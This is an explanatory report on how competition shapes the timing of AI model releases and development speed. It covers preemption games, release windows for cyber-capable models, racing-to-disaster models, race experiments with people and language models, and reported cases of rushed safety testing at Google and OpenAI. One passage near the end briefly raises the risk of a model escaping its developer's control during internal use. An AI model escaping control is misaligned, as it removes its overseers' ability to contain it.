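Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, sets out the model in terms of four profits. Each firm earns P0 a month before anyone adopts. The leader adopts at time T1 and earns PL a month until the follower adopts at time T2. The follower earns PF in the meantime, and both earn P2 afterwards. PL is the highest of these and PF the lowest. A firm that adopts at time T also pays a one-off cost k(T), which falls over time. Leaving out interest, the leader does better than the follower by

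(PL − PF) × (T2 − T1) − [k(T1) − k(T2)]

The leader gains extra profit for as long as its lead lasts, but it pays more because it adopts early.

In Reinganum's game, both firms commit to a date at the start. One adopts early, the other adopts late, and the early firm earns more. The late firm has no reason to adopt just before the early firm, because the early firm would still adopt on its planned date and the late firm's lead would last only a moment.

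Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, dropped Reinganum's assumption that firms commit to their dates in advance. If firms can watch each other and change their plans, then once one firm adopts, its rival prefers to wait until the later date, T2. The first firm keeps its lead until then, so each firm tries to move just before the other. This pushes the first adoption date earlier until leading is worth no more than following. AI developers can change a launch date at short notice, so this model fits them better than Reinganum's.

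### A worked example

Suppose that two developers are working on similar models. The one that launches first, in month t, earns

L(t) = 10 + 8t − t²

and the other earns 18. Waiting until month 1 adds 7 to the leader's payoff because the model improves. The second month adds 5, the third 3 and the fourth 1. After that, further improvement is worth less than the sales lost by waiting. A developer with no rival would launch in month 4 and earn 26.

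With a rival, that plan fails. If one developer intends to launch in month 4, the other can earn almost 26 by launching a day earlier, instead of 18 as the follower. The first developer expects this and plans to launch a day before that. The same reasoning applies at every date when the leader would earn more than 18, so it stops only when

10 + 8t − t² = 18

The solution is t = 4 − √8, or about 1.2. Both developers then earn 18, whichever of them leads. Neither wants to launch earlier, since a launch in month 1 would earn only 17. If one had led in month 4, they would have earned 44 between them instead of 36, so the rush eliminates the entire advantage of 8 that made leading attractive.

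If the follower earns F, the launch comes at month 4 − √(26 − F), as long as F is between 10 and 26:

| Follower's payoff | Month of first launch | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 18 | 1.2 | 18 |
| 24 | 2.6 | 24 |
| 25 | 3.0 | 25 |
| 26 | 4.0 | 26 |

Even a small advantage to going first makes the launch much earlier. When the follower earns 25, leading in the best month is worth only 4% more than following, yet the launch comes a full month early. The leader's payoff is almost flat around month 4, so a developer loses very little by moving slightly ahead of its rival, and many such moves add up.

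In *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, Steg (2016) uses the term "preemption region" for a period in which both firms would rather lead than follow. With a follower's payoff of 18, the region runs from month 1.2 to month 6.8, and the launch comes at its start.

How quickly the developers can react also affects what they earn. Suppose they could launch only at the start of a month, and a coin toss decided who counted as first if both chose the same month. Both would then choose month 2 and expect to earn 20 each, compared with 18 when each can launch a day before the other.

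Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from pre-emption is small enough, both firms can adopt together at a later date that suits them better. Two AI developers that could each answer the other's launch within days might be in this position, since neither would gain much of a lead by launching first.

### When it pays to go second

Once the follower earns more than 26, following is more profitable than leading, even in the best month. This second-mover advantage turns the contest into a war of attrition, in which each developer wants the other to go first. *Quick or Persistent?* (2015) points out that it is often unclear beforehand which kind of contest a market will become.

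Waiting is still costly, because the leader's payoff falls after month 4. Suppose the follower earns 28 and each developer picks its date at random. Each must be just willing to keep waiting, so the rate h(t) at which its rival launches has to satisfy

h(t) × [28 − L(t)] = 2t − 8

The left side is the expected gain from waiting for the rival to launch first, and the right side is the fall in the leader's payoff. Under this rule, there is a 50% chance that one of them has launched by about month 4.9. In this example, a modest second-mover advantage therefore delays the launch by weeks but does not prevent it.

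Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993), in *Better Late than Early*, study a product that keeps improving until its launch, which is closer to an AI model than a finished invention is. They find that firms can either rush to launch or launch in an orderly sequence. In the orderly case, one firm launches at its own best time and has the market to itself for a while. The other keeps developing, launches a better product and earns more. In their numerical example, this happens when customers differ enough in how much they value quality, because the two products then compete less fiercely on price. AI customers differ in this way, since some will pay a high price for the best model and others want a cheap one for routine work.

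Dutta and colleagues show that an established firm may have to launch first, even though it has a reason to wait: the new product would replace an old one that still earns money. If a newcomer lets its own best launch date pass, the established firm can infer that the newcomer plans to launch second, and its best response is to launch first. The newcomer launches first only when the old product's profits are large enough.

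Income from an old product can also run out. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) analyses firms that earn money while they wait but use up a limited stock, such as inventory or reserved AI computing power. When a rival moves, the remaining firm may earn more for a time, but it also incurs a penalty for being last. A developer might similarly keep selling a cheap older model after its competitor has moved to an expensive new one, until the old model falls too far behind.

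### Imitation and the value of waiting

An AI follower might do well by copying the leader. If copying raises the follower's payoff from 18 to 24, the launch moves from month 1.2 to month 2.6. If copying also lowers the leader's payoff by 2 at every date, the leader's best payoff falls to 24, the same as the follower's, and the rush to launch first disappears.

*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) analyses distillation by a competitor that pays the normal price for an established developer's outputs. The copy never quite matches the original. As the established developer raises its price from a low level, the competitor copies more at first. Beyond a certain price, it copies less because it can win customers with a cheap, weaker model.

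Sen and colleagues also show that a large enough penalty would stop the copying if the developer could detect it reliably. A developer that could not might launch a cheaper distilled model of its own to compete with the copy. They do not study launch dates, but in the worked example either defence would lower the follower's payoff and so bring the launch forward, which means that better protection against copying can renew the pressure to launch first.

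Copying takes time, which gives the leader a temporary advantage. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind proprietary models on December 3, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. If leading is worth $100 million a month more than following, a 93-day lead is worth about $300 million and a 177-day lead almost $600 million.

The measured lag of open models behind closed ones depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* estimates four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. These figures overstate a developer's lead over its closest competitors, which sell closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) adds that the gap resets with every release cycle, so a developer has to regain its lead each time.

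Firms in the classic models wait because adoption gets cheaper. An AI developer may wait for lower running costs, further training or more testing. When rivals compete, a larger gain from waiting can lead to an earlier launch. Suppose the 8t in the example becomes 10t. A developer alone would now wait until month 5 and earn 35. With two rivals, the first launch would come at month 0.9, even earlier than before, because leading has become more valuable at every date while following still earns 18. The launch moves later only if the follower benefits too. If the follower's payoff also rose by 9, to 27, the first launch would come at month 2.2. Faster technical progress therefore does not necessarily give developers more time for testing.

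### Uncertainty about rivals and customers

In the example, each developer knows exactly what the other could launch, but in practice rivals see each other's progress only after a lag, as in Fudenberg and Koh's game.

Suppose that a developer knows only that its rival might launch at any time, at a steady rate h per month. It should wait as long as the improvement in its model is worth more than the risk of losing the lead, and launch when

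8 − 2t = h × [L(t) − 18]

| Rate at which the rival launches | Best month to launch |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 |
| 10% a month | 3.6 |
| 25% a month | 3.1 |
| 50% a month | 2.5 |
| Certain to launch just before any planned date | 1.2 |

A developer loses a few weeks of preparation when the threat is vague and almost three months when the rival is known to be ready. In the table, the rival's behaviour is fixed, but the rival faces the same choice and may react.

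Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, allow for that reaction in a model of firms that improve their inventions in secret. They find that firms wait longer to announce than they would if they could see each other's progress. As time passes without an announcement, each firm becomes more afraid that the other is about to announce, and settles for a smaller improvement. Firms announce sooner if their results are likely to leak. When each firm's payoff depends only on its own progress, firms also announce earlier than they would if they shared profits.

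A capability demonstration may therefore indirectly harm safety testing. Rivals learn from it how far the developer has got, and they may hurry their own launches in response.

A developer may not know whether it has a serious rival. Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012), in *Potential competition in preemption games*, find that secrecy about rivals tends to preserve some of the profit that a rush would destroy. The pressure to launch can ease over time as well as build.

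Uncertainty about whether a product will succeed can make firms wait for a different reason. Suppose that a new kind of AI product fails with some probability, in which case the leader loses 10 and the follower, having seen the failure, stays out and earns nothing. If p is the chance of success, leading in the best month beats following when

26p − 10(1 − p) > 18p

This requires a chance of success above about 56%. Below that, each developer would rather wait to see whether the other's release succeeds. Hoppe describes a fuller model in which a slightly lower chance of success can leave both firms better off, because it stops them from rushing. A release can also fail for reasons that aren't commercial. Other developers learned something about how the government might treat their own models from the suspension of Fable 5 in June, without having to withdraw a model themselves.

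A market can also switch between the two kinds of contest as demand grows. *A duopoly preemption game with two alternative stochastic investment choices* (Dahl and Stokkereit, 2019) models a leader that has the market to itself at first and a follower that sees whether the leader's technology was profitable and can copy it more cheaply. For some values of costs and profits, firms race to be first at two separate levels of demand and are reluctant to lead at others.

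### Many launches and many rivals

Most of these models let each firm act only once, but AI developers launch repeatedly. Dutta and colleagues themselves regard the single launch as a controversial simplification.

A developer can improve a model after release, so it loses less by launching early. Suppose that updates raise the leader's payoff from an immediate launch to 22, while month 4 is still the best time to launch and still earns 26. Because 22 exceeds the follower's payoff of 18, the developers now launch immediately. This payoff may leave out harm to the public that occurs before an update.

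A developer beaten to one launch also has another chance within months. This raises the follower's payoff and weakens the incentive to rush, although the loss lasts longer when customers are hard to win back.

Few economic models deal with repeated launches, and their results depend heavily on how firms compete. *Preemptive Adoptions of an Emerging Technology* (Riordan and Salant, 1994) finds that if two firms compete purely on price, the same firm adopts every new technology and the cost of staying ahead uses up all its profit. The result need not hold in other kinds of market, and one firm always leading does not look much like AI, where customers have gone back and forth between Anthropic and OpenAI.

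One company could still dominate if its rivals gave up. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can make competitors drop out of a race, unless a firm that is behind can leap ahead. AI developers can leap ahead with a single strong model, which helps explain why several of them keep racing.

Fudenberg and Tirole show that the equal payoffs in their two-firm game do not carry over to markets with more firms. The example's exact dates are therefore a poor guide to when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others will launch, even if fear of a rival still leads them to launch earlier.

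Evidence from older industries is mixed. Hoppe cites a study of US daily newspapers in the 1960s, which found that a newspaper was less likely to adopt offset printing presses if its only local rival had closed. This is consistent with newspapers adopting early to get ahead of each other. A study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found little sign that the order of adoption mattered.

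### Committing to a release window

A developer can also give some users a model before others. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, apply this idea to models that can find security flaws, which help both the people who fix software and the people who attack it. The developer commits to a window of W weeks. Defenders get the model immediately, and attackers get it when it becomes public W weeks later. The developer can instead release it to everyone at once or withhold it from both sides. It chooses the option with the highest value of

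defenders' welfare − c × (weeks withheld from attackers)

where c is the cost of a week's delay. Defenders' welfare is mainly the damage from attacks, counted as a negative number.

Defenders have more to do than attackers. They must find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write code to exploit it, or work backwards from a published patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. With Mythos Preview, an attacker has a 31% chance each week of finding a flaw and, after finding one, a 26% chance each week of writing a working exploit. The two steps together take an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks.

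The same calculation for a single flaw, leaving out exploits made from patches, gives these averages:

| Who has which model | Exploit ready | Patch shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only defenders have Mythos Preview; attackers have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up everyone but leaves defenders further behind. Giving it only to defenders puts them ahead.

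The full model leads to the same conclusion. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview together, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and defenders' welfare barely changes. When the move is from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview and there are two flaws to fix, the developer's best choice is a 24-week window, which lowers the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 with an immediate public release. With only one flaw, the best window is about 12 weeks, so the exact length is not a reliable guide for real launches.

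Landolt and colleagues also varied their estimates of what each model can do, and early access for defenders was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the trials. The estimates came from five experts simulated by a single AI model, GPT-5.1, so the differences among them probably understate the real uncertainty, which weakens the support for early access.

There is some practical evidence that early access helps. Before the public could use Mythos Preview, Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. When Fable 5 came out nine weeks after the partners' preview, Anthropic had blocked its cybersecurity abilities, so attackers did not gain full access.

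The cost of delay is the least certain number in the model. Landolt and colleagues had no public data for it and set c at 0.05, where 1 is the damage an exploit does in a week to users without a patch. If a month's delay costs $390 million, as in the earlier example for Anthropic, a week costs about $90 million. The setting implies that one such exploit does $1.8 billion of damage a week. That looks far too high for an ordinary flaw, and a lower figure would justify a shorter window. But the model has only two flaws, and a real release could expose hundreds.

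The developer in the model also counts all of the defenders' losses as its own. The 24-week window improves the defenders' welfare by 3.48, while the developer loses 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 by waiting. A developer that gave the defenders' benefit only a tenth of its full weight would count it as 0.35 and prefer an immediate release to a 24-week window, though a shorter window might still be worthwhile.

The model leaves out competing developers. If a rival released an equally capable AI model to the public in week 8, attackers could use that one instead. The remaining 16 weeks would protect nobody but would still cost the first developer 0.8. That developer would want to end the window early, so its commitment would be hard to keep for the same reason that Reinganum's fixed dates are hard to keep.

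Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matches the cyber capabilities of closed models from six to seven months earlier. A 24-week window would end shortly before an open-weight model caught up, but a closed competitor could make the window pointless much sooner.

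## Racing when speed raises the risk of disaster

In the launch-timing games, a developer that hurries loses only some profit. Other models add a danger that grows with speed and threatens every competitor. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each can improve its chance of winning by skimping on safety precautions.

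In a simplified race between two equally able teams, winning safely is worth 100 and any other outcome is worth nothing. If both teams take full precautions, each wins half the time and expects 50. If only one team cuts corners, it wins 80% of the time but causes a disaster in a fifth of its wins, so it expects 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64, while the careful team expects 20. If both cut corners, each expects 40. Each team expects more by cutting corners, whatever the other does, so both end up with 40 instead of 50.

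The outcome changes if the teams mind losing less. If each valued the other's safe success at 90, mutual caution would be worth 95 to each team, and cutting corners alone would be worth only 82. Armstrong and colleagues find that more hostility between teams, which they call enmity, and more teams both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They also find that it rises when teams know more about each other. For instance, a team that knows it is slightly behind may see that a small cut in safety would put it ahead.

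### Fudenberg and Koh's model

Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their precautions once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. Their model has four parts:

- **Capability.** Each firm develops at a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability A is the total of its past speeds. The more capable firm sets the frontier.
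- **Safety threshold.** This represents the state of safety research and of society's preparations. It rises at a steady speed g, which is slower than full-speed development.
- **Hazard.** The rate at which disaster strikes is zero while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard is positive and may grow with the distance. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.
- **Profit.** Until then, firm 1 earns exp(αA₁ − βA₂), and firm 2 earns the same with the labels reversed. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, equal progress benefits both.

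Development itself costs nothing in the model, which is a large simplification for this industry.

Racing means developing at speed 1. Pacing means developing at speed g, so that the frontier stays on the threshold and there is no risk. If two tied firms start on the threshold, their profits grow at α − β a year when both race and at g(α − β) when both pace. With a discount rate of r and a constant hazard of λ, the two paths are worth

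racing: 1 / [r + λ − (α − β)]

pacing: 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

in multiples of current annual profit. Pacing is worth at least as much when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right side is the profit growth both firms give up by slowing down together. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.10, pacing is worth at least as much as racing once the hazard reaches 5% a year. When the hazard changes with distance, λ is the effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing worth the same as it is under the changing hazard.

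The next table uses these figures with illustrative values of α = 0.30, β = 0.20 and r = 0.15. An equilibrium is a pair of plans in which neither firm would gain by changing only its own plan.

| Hazard per year | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Racing only |
| 5% | 10 | 10 | Both |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | Both |
| 15% | 5 | 10 | Both |
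| 20% | 4 | 10 | Pacing only |

If racing has a disaster hazard rate of 10% a year, the chance of disaster within ten years is 63%. Pacing carries no risk of disaster and is worth 50% more to the firms than racing, but they may still race.

### Why racing can persist

Slowing down alone achieves much less than slowing down together. If two firms are tied and only one slows, the other still advances the frontier at full speed, so the slower firm loses profit without reducing the risk of disaster.

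A firm that is ahead can reduce the risk by slowing, but only until its rival catches up. While it slows, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, or 15% a year in the example. If its rival slowed too, the firm would get back (1 − g)β, or 10%, and lose only 5%. So when the hazard is between 5% and 15%, each firm prefers that both slow, but would rather race if it expects its rival to race. Above 15%, a leader gains by slowing even if its rival never slows, and racing at every stage is no longer an equilibrium.

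Below 5%, pacing cannot last because either firm can earn at least the racing payoff by breaking away, whatever the other does. Above 5%, the firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either breaks away. The threat is credible when the hazard never exceeds 15%, because racing is then each firm's best response to a rival that races.

Even firms that are willing to pace may race if their capabilities are already too far above the threshold. A pause leaves those capabilities in place, so the risk continues until safety work catches up. At a hazard of 10%, tied firms in the example would pause only if safety work could catch up within about three years and three months. In this model, an agreement to slow down is therefore easier to reach early.

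Faster safety work also makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs in the example fall from 5% to 2% and from 15% to 6%. Firms that are more patient also favour pacing if the hazard grows with distance, because they care more about the high risks late in a race.

### How a longer release lag undermines pacing

In the version of the game with a fixed release lag, a new capability earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after L years. A firm that has agreed to pace can therefore race for L years before its rival finds out, which gives it a lead of (1 − g)L. If g is 0.5, a six-month lag gives it a lead of three months of full-speed development.

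With a constant hazard, breaking away is worth

1/a − (1/a − 1/b) × exp(−aL)

where b = r + λ − α + β and a = r + λ − α + gβ. Pacing survives only if this is no more than the value of pacing, which is 10 in the example. That gives a maximum lag for each hazard:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 6 months |
| 6% | 1 year |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 10% | 5.8 years |
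| 15% or more | Any lag |

Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag in this version of the model.

OpenAI's lag for GPT-4 was about six months. With these figures, a lag of that length would make pacing unworkable only if the hazard were between 5% and 5.5%, so the effect is small. The effect is larger when profits depend more on being ahead. If α were 0.70 and β were 0.60, the longest workable lag at a hazard of 6% would fall from a year to about four months.

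The problem is that rivals can't see what a firm is developing, and firms can remedy this without releasing models earlier. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their internal progress, for instance by having evaluators such as METR work inside the company. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases danger, which appears to conflict with this suggestion, but teams in their model act only once, so a team can't use what it learns to respond to a rival that cuts corners.

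### Firms that stop for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead study how two firms choose when to stop development. Each firm develops at full speed until it stops permanently. Only development is dangerous, so the risk ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning money from what they have built.

If two competing firms each see immediately when the other stops, they always advance the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. But they never go past the point where a firm would stop even if it wrongly believed its rival was about to stop too. A firm at that upper limit can safely stop first, because its rival will see this and have no reason to continue.

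When a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped racing, the upper limit may not hold. Both firms may then race forever, which makes disaster certain. In one of the paper's numerical examples, though, slow detection alone would keep firms racing only if it took more than 15 periods on average, whereas racing leads to disaster after an average of one period.

Distrust is a more serious obstacle, because each firm may fear that its rival is irrational and will never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster news about a rival can at first make matters worse. A firm then loses little by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, but if both firms wait for proof, neither stops.

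In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational. Two rational firms can still agree to stop on the same date if news takes longer than about 2.3 periods on average. They cannot cooperate if it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, but cooperation becomes possible again below that range. A slight improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm, even though a large one would help.

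### How much slower a common rule would be

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how long three labs would take to go from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 18 months if they raced and 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff.

Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and customers get the rest. A lab's payoff is

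chance that no disaster happens × discount for time × (chance of winning × prize + base value)

An earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

Delay gives safety research more time, which lowers the total hazard over the whole period. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if this reduction is at least

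Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the total is about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, the delay would be worthwhile for a reduction of just 0.25%.

The racing figure is higher for two reasons. First, each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, because the other two labs bear the rest. This raises the requirement from 0.25% to 0.75%. Second, the contest for the prize adds the other 7.5 percentage points. Under a common rule no lab gains a head start, so speed no longer helps a lab win the prize.

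To estimate how much of the extra risk from racing is due to the contest, Gan removes one cause at a time. The estimate depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes and on how dangerous full-speed development is.

| | 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed | 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Share of the extra risk due to the contest, if it is removed before the other cause | 91% | 69% |
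| The same share, if the contest is removed after the other cause | 39% | 20% |
| Average of these two shares | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard is three times as willing to take risks for any private gain, including the prize. The headline 91% is therefore the highest of several reasonable answers. At the lower level of danger, the contest accounts for less than half of the extra risk on average.

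#### Restraint, safety work and open publication

A lab achieves little by slowing down alone. If one lab cut its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals would cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that a rule binding every lab would bring.

With more labs, the race would also be shorter and catastrophe more likely. Two racing labs would take about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four would take under 15 months, with an 81% chance. Armstrong and colleagues likewise found that more teams mean more danger.

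Better safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, but labs offset part of the gain by racing faster. If the research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same speed, but only to 66% once they sped up. For the same reason, Gan argues, the White House Accord, which audits safety but doesn't limit speed, would not slow the race.

If the labs published every finding immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, a lab that delayed publication would still have a head start, and foreign competitors could also use the findings.

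#### Assumed inputs and missing revenue

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and sets κ to the value that makes this their best choice. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this fast, but not whether they do.

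No value of κ works if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. Those estimates are not specific to full-speed development, so they may understate its risk, but they are low enough to raise doubts about the model's calibration.

The payoff also leaves out revenue from customers, so the model does not include the pressure to pay for computing power. This omission matters most for the 69-month path, because Gan assumes that each lab's computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does. By the end, a lab would have about 2,900 times as much as at the start. The common rule allows only 0.06% of a lab's computing power for capability research, but by then that share would be more than all the computing power the lab began with.

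Somebody would have to pay for those chips. The labs could use almost all of them to serve customers, which might bring in a lot of money. But their models would improve slowly, and customer demand might be too low to justify the growth. If revenue fell short, the labs would have fewer chips and the transition could take even longer than 69 months.

A less extreme rule would still help. If labs could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best common rule would take 30 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

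### Experiments on falling behind

These models assume that firms calculate their best response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. Of the 471 people they recruited online, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

Participants played in pairs, each running a company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

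Neither of the researchers' main preregistered predictions was confirmed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to gamble did not predict their choices. From the second round on, participants in both of these groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 64% in a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added later.

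The higher risk may have had so little effect because the rules made a small lead very valuable at every level of risk. Over nine rounds against an opponent who always chose Safe, a player who also always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 units. A player who chose Unsafe just once would win the race, with an expected payoff of about 99 units and only a 10% chance of a setback, even when the maximum risk was set at 90%.

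The clearest other pattern the researchers found was that people copied their opponents. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player's own last choice had been Unsafe, the estimates suggest that players who were behind chose Unsafe less often. The experiment also had no group without a competitor, so it cannot show how much risk people would have taken without a race. A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who suffered it, while a disaster in the economic models hurts everyone.

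A follow-up paper, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), compared these people with seven language models playing the same game and found no common pattern among the models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time on average. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

People also varied more in how they played. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into 11 common patterns of play. The human games included all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. A model whose average matches the human average may therefore still be a poor stand-in for people in a simulated race.

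A model can also make a valid move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The larger models may do better. The behavioural results are exploratory and depend on how the researchers worded the game.

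### Development speed and release dates

Most of this research is about how quickly companies develop AI, not when they release it. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' paper compete to build the first AI, and the labs in Gan's paper compete to reach a level of capability. In the experiment, one choice determines both progress and immediate earnings. Fudenberg and Koh include a release lag, but neither firm can change it.

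Letting firms choose the lag could alter the results. A firm that kept to an agreed pace would have reason to release quickly, both to start earning money from its new model and to show rivals that it had not secretly gone faster. A firm that had broken the agreement would have to choose between selling its better model and hiding its lead.

The effect on safety would depend on where the danger comes from. In Fudenberg and Koh's version with a lag, only released models can cause a disaster. Holding a model back for a month prevents customers from misusing it during that month, but does not protect against the model escaping control while the developer's own staff are using it.

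## Cases in which competition moved release dates or shortened testing

Companies rarely explain why they chose a launch date, and a launch soon after a rival's is weak evidence that competition set the date. GovAI counted 375 releases by four companies over eight years, an average of one every eight days. If a company's rivals made three-quarters of those releases, on random dates, about 74% of the company's own launches would fall within two weeks after a rival's by chance.

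Internal messages, changed dates, shortened tests and staff testimony are better evidence. They can support the claim that a company put a launch date ahead of safety concerns, or the claim that a rival affected the date. The table grades the evidence for each claim separately. Strong evidence means internal documents or an admission from inside the company. Moderate evidence is credible but incomplete, such as several anonymous accounts. Weak evidence is only timing or an outsider's interpretation.

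| Case | Safety concerns gave way to the date | A rival affected the date |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard, March 2023 | Strong | Moderate |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, May 2024 | Strong | Weak |
| OpenAI after DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | None | Moderate |
| OpenAI's testing times, April 2025 | Moderate | Weak |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Weak | Moderate |
| OpenAI's test monitoring, 2026 | Strong | Weak |

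No case has strong evidence both that testing was rushed and that competition was the reason. Staff have documented hurried or poorly monitored tests in some detail, but they seldom know why executives wanted a particular date.

### Google's Bard

By 2021 Google had refused to release the chatbot that Noam Shazeer helped develop there. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public less than four months later.

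Google asked employees to test Bard shortly before the launch. One called it "a pathological liar", and another found that following its instructions for landing a plane would lead to a crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. In February, an employee had written in a note that Bard was "worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 colleagues saw the note, according to Futurism's *AI ethics has taken a back seat*.

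Bloomberg drew on internal documents and on 18 current and former workers, who described Google as racing to keep up with its competitors and giving its ethical commitments less priority. Google's change of mind about releasing a chatbot supports their account, since it released one only after ChatGPT had become popular. But the technology also improved between 2021 and 2023, so Google might have eventually released a chatbot even without ChatGPT.

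The evidence shows that Google overruled objections, but not how many weeks of testing it had planned or cut. Google labelled Bard an experiment and added prominent disclaimers. Prakash reports in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* (2023) that Pichai warned employees that "things will go wrong", although thousands of people had already tested the chatbot. Labels and a gradual release can limit the harm from a faulty product, but they do not fix the faults.

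### GPT-4o

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. The launch was the company's first major opportunity to apply its Preparedness Framework, a policy for testing models for catastrophic risks. Under the rules published with OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company could deploy only models it rated medium risk or lower after adding safeguards, so the tests were supposed to determine whether the launch could go ahead.

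OpenAI's testers fitted the safety evaluations for GPT-4 Omni into a single week despite complaints from employees, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Sun Journal. Three people told the Post that the safety team felt pressure to meet a May release date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had sent invitations to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

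The evidence is strong because a member of the preparedness team also acknowledged the problem, telling the Post that the company had squeezed the timing to meet the launch date and was "rethinking our whole way of doing it", as Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* reports. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson conceded the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners.

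Both accounts could be accurate. Testers may have completed every required test by working long hours, and many employees expected the model to pass. But a week leaves very little time to repeat a test with a surprising result or to fix a fault. OpenAI published the findings in its system card on August 8, 87 days after the announcement.

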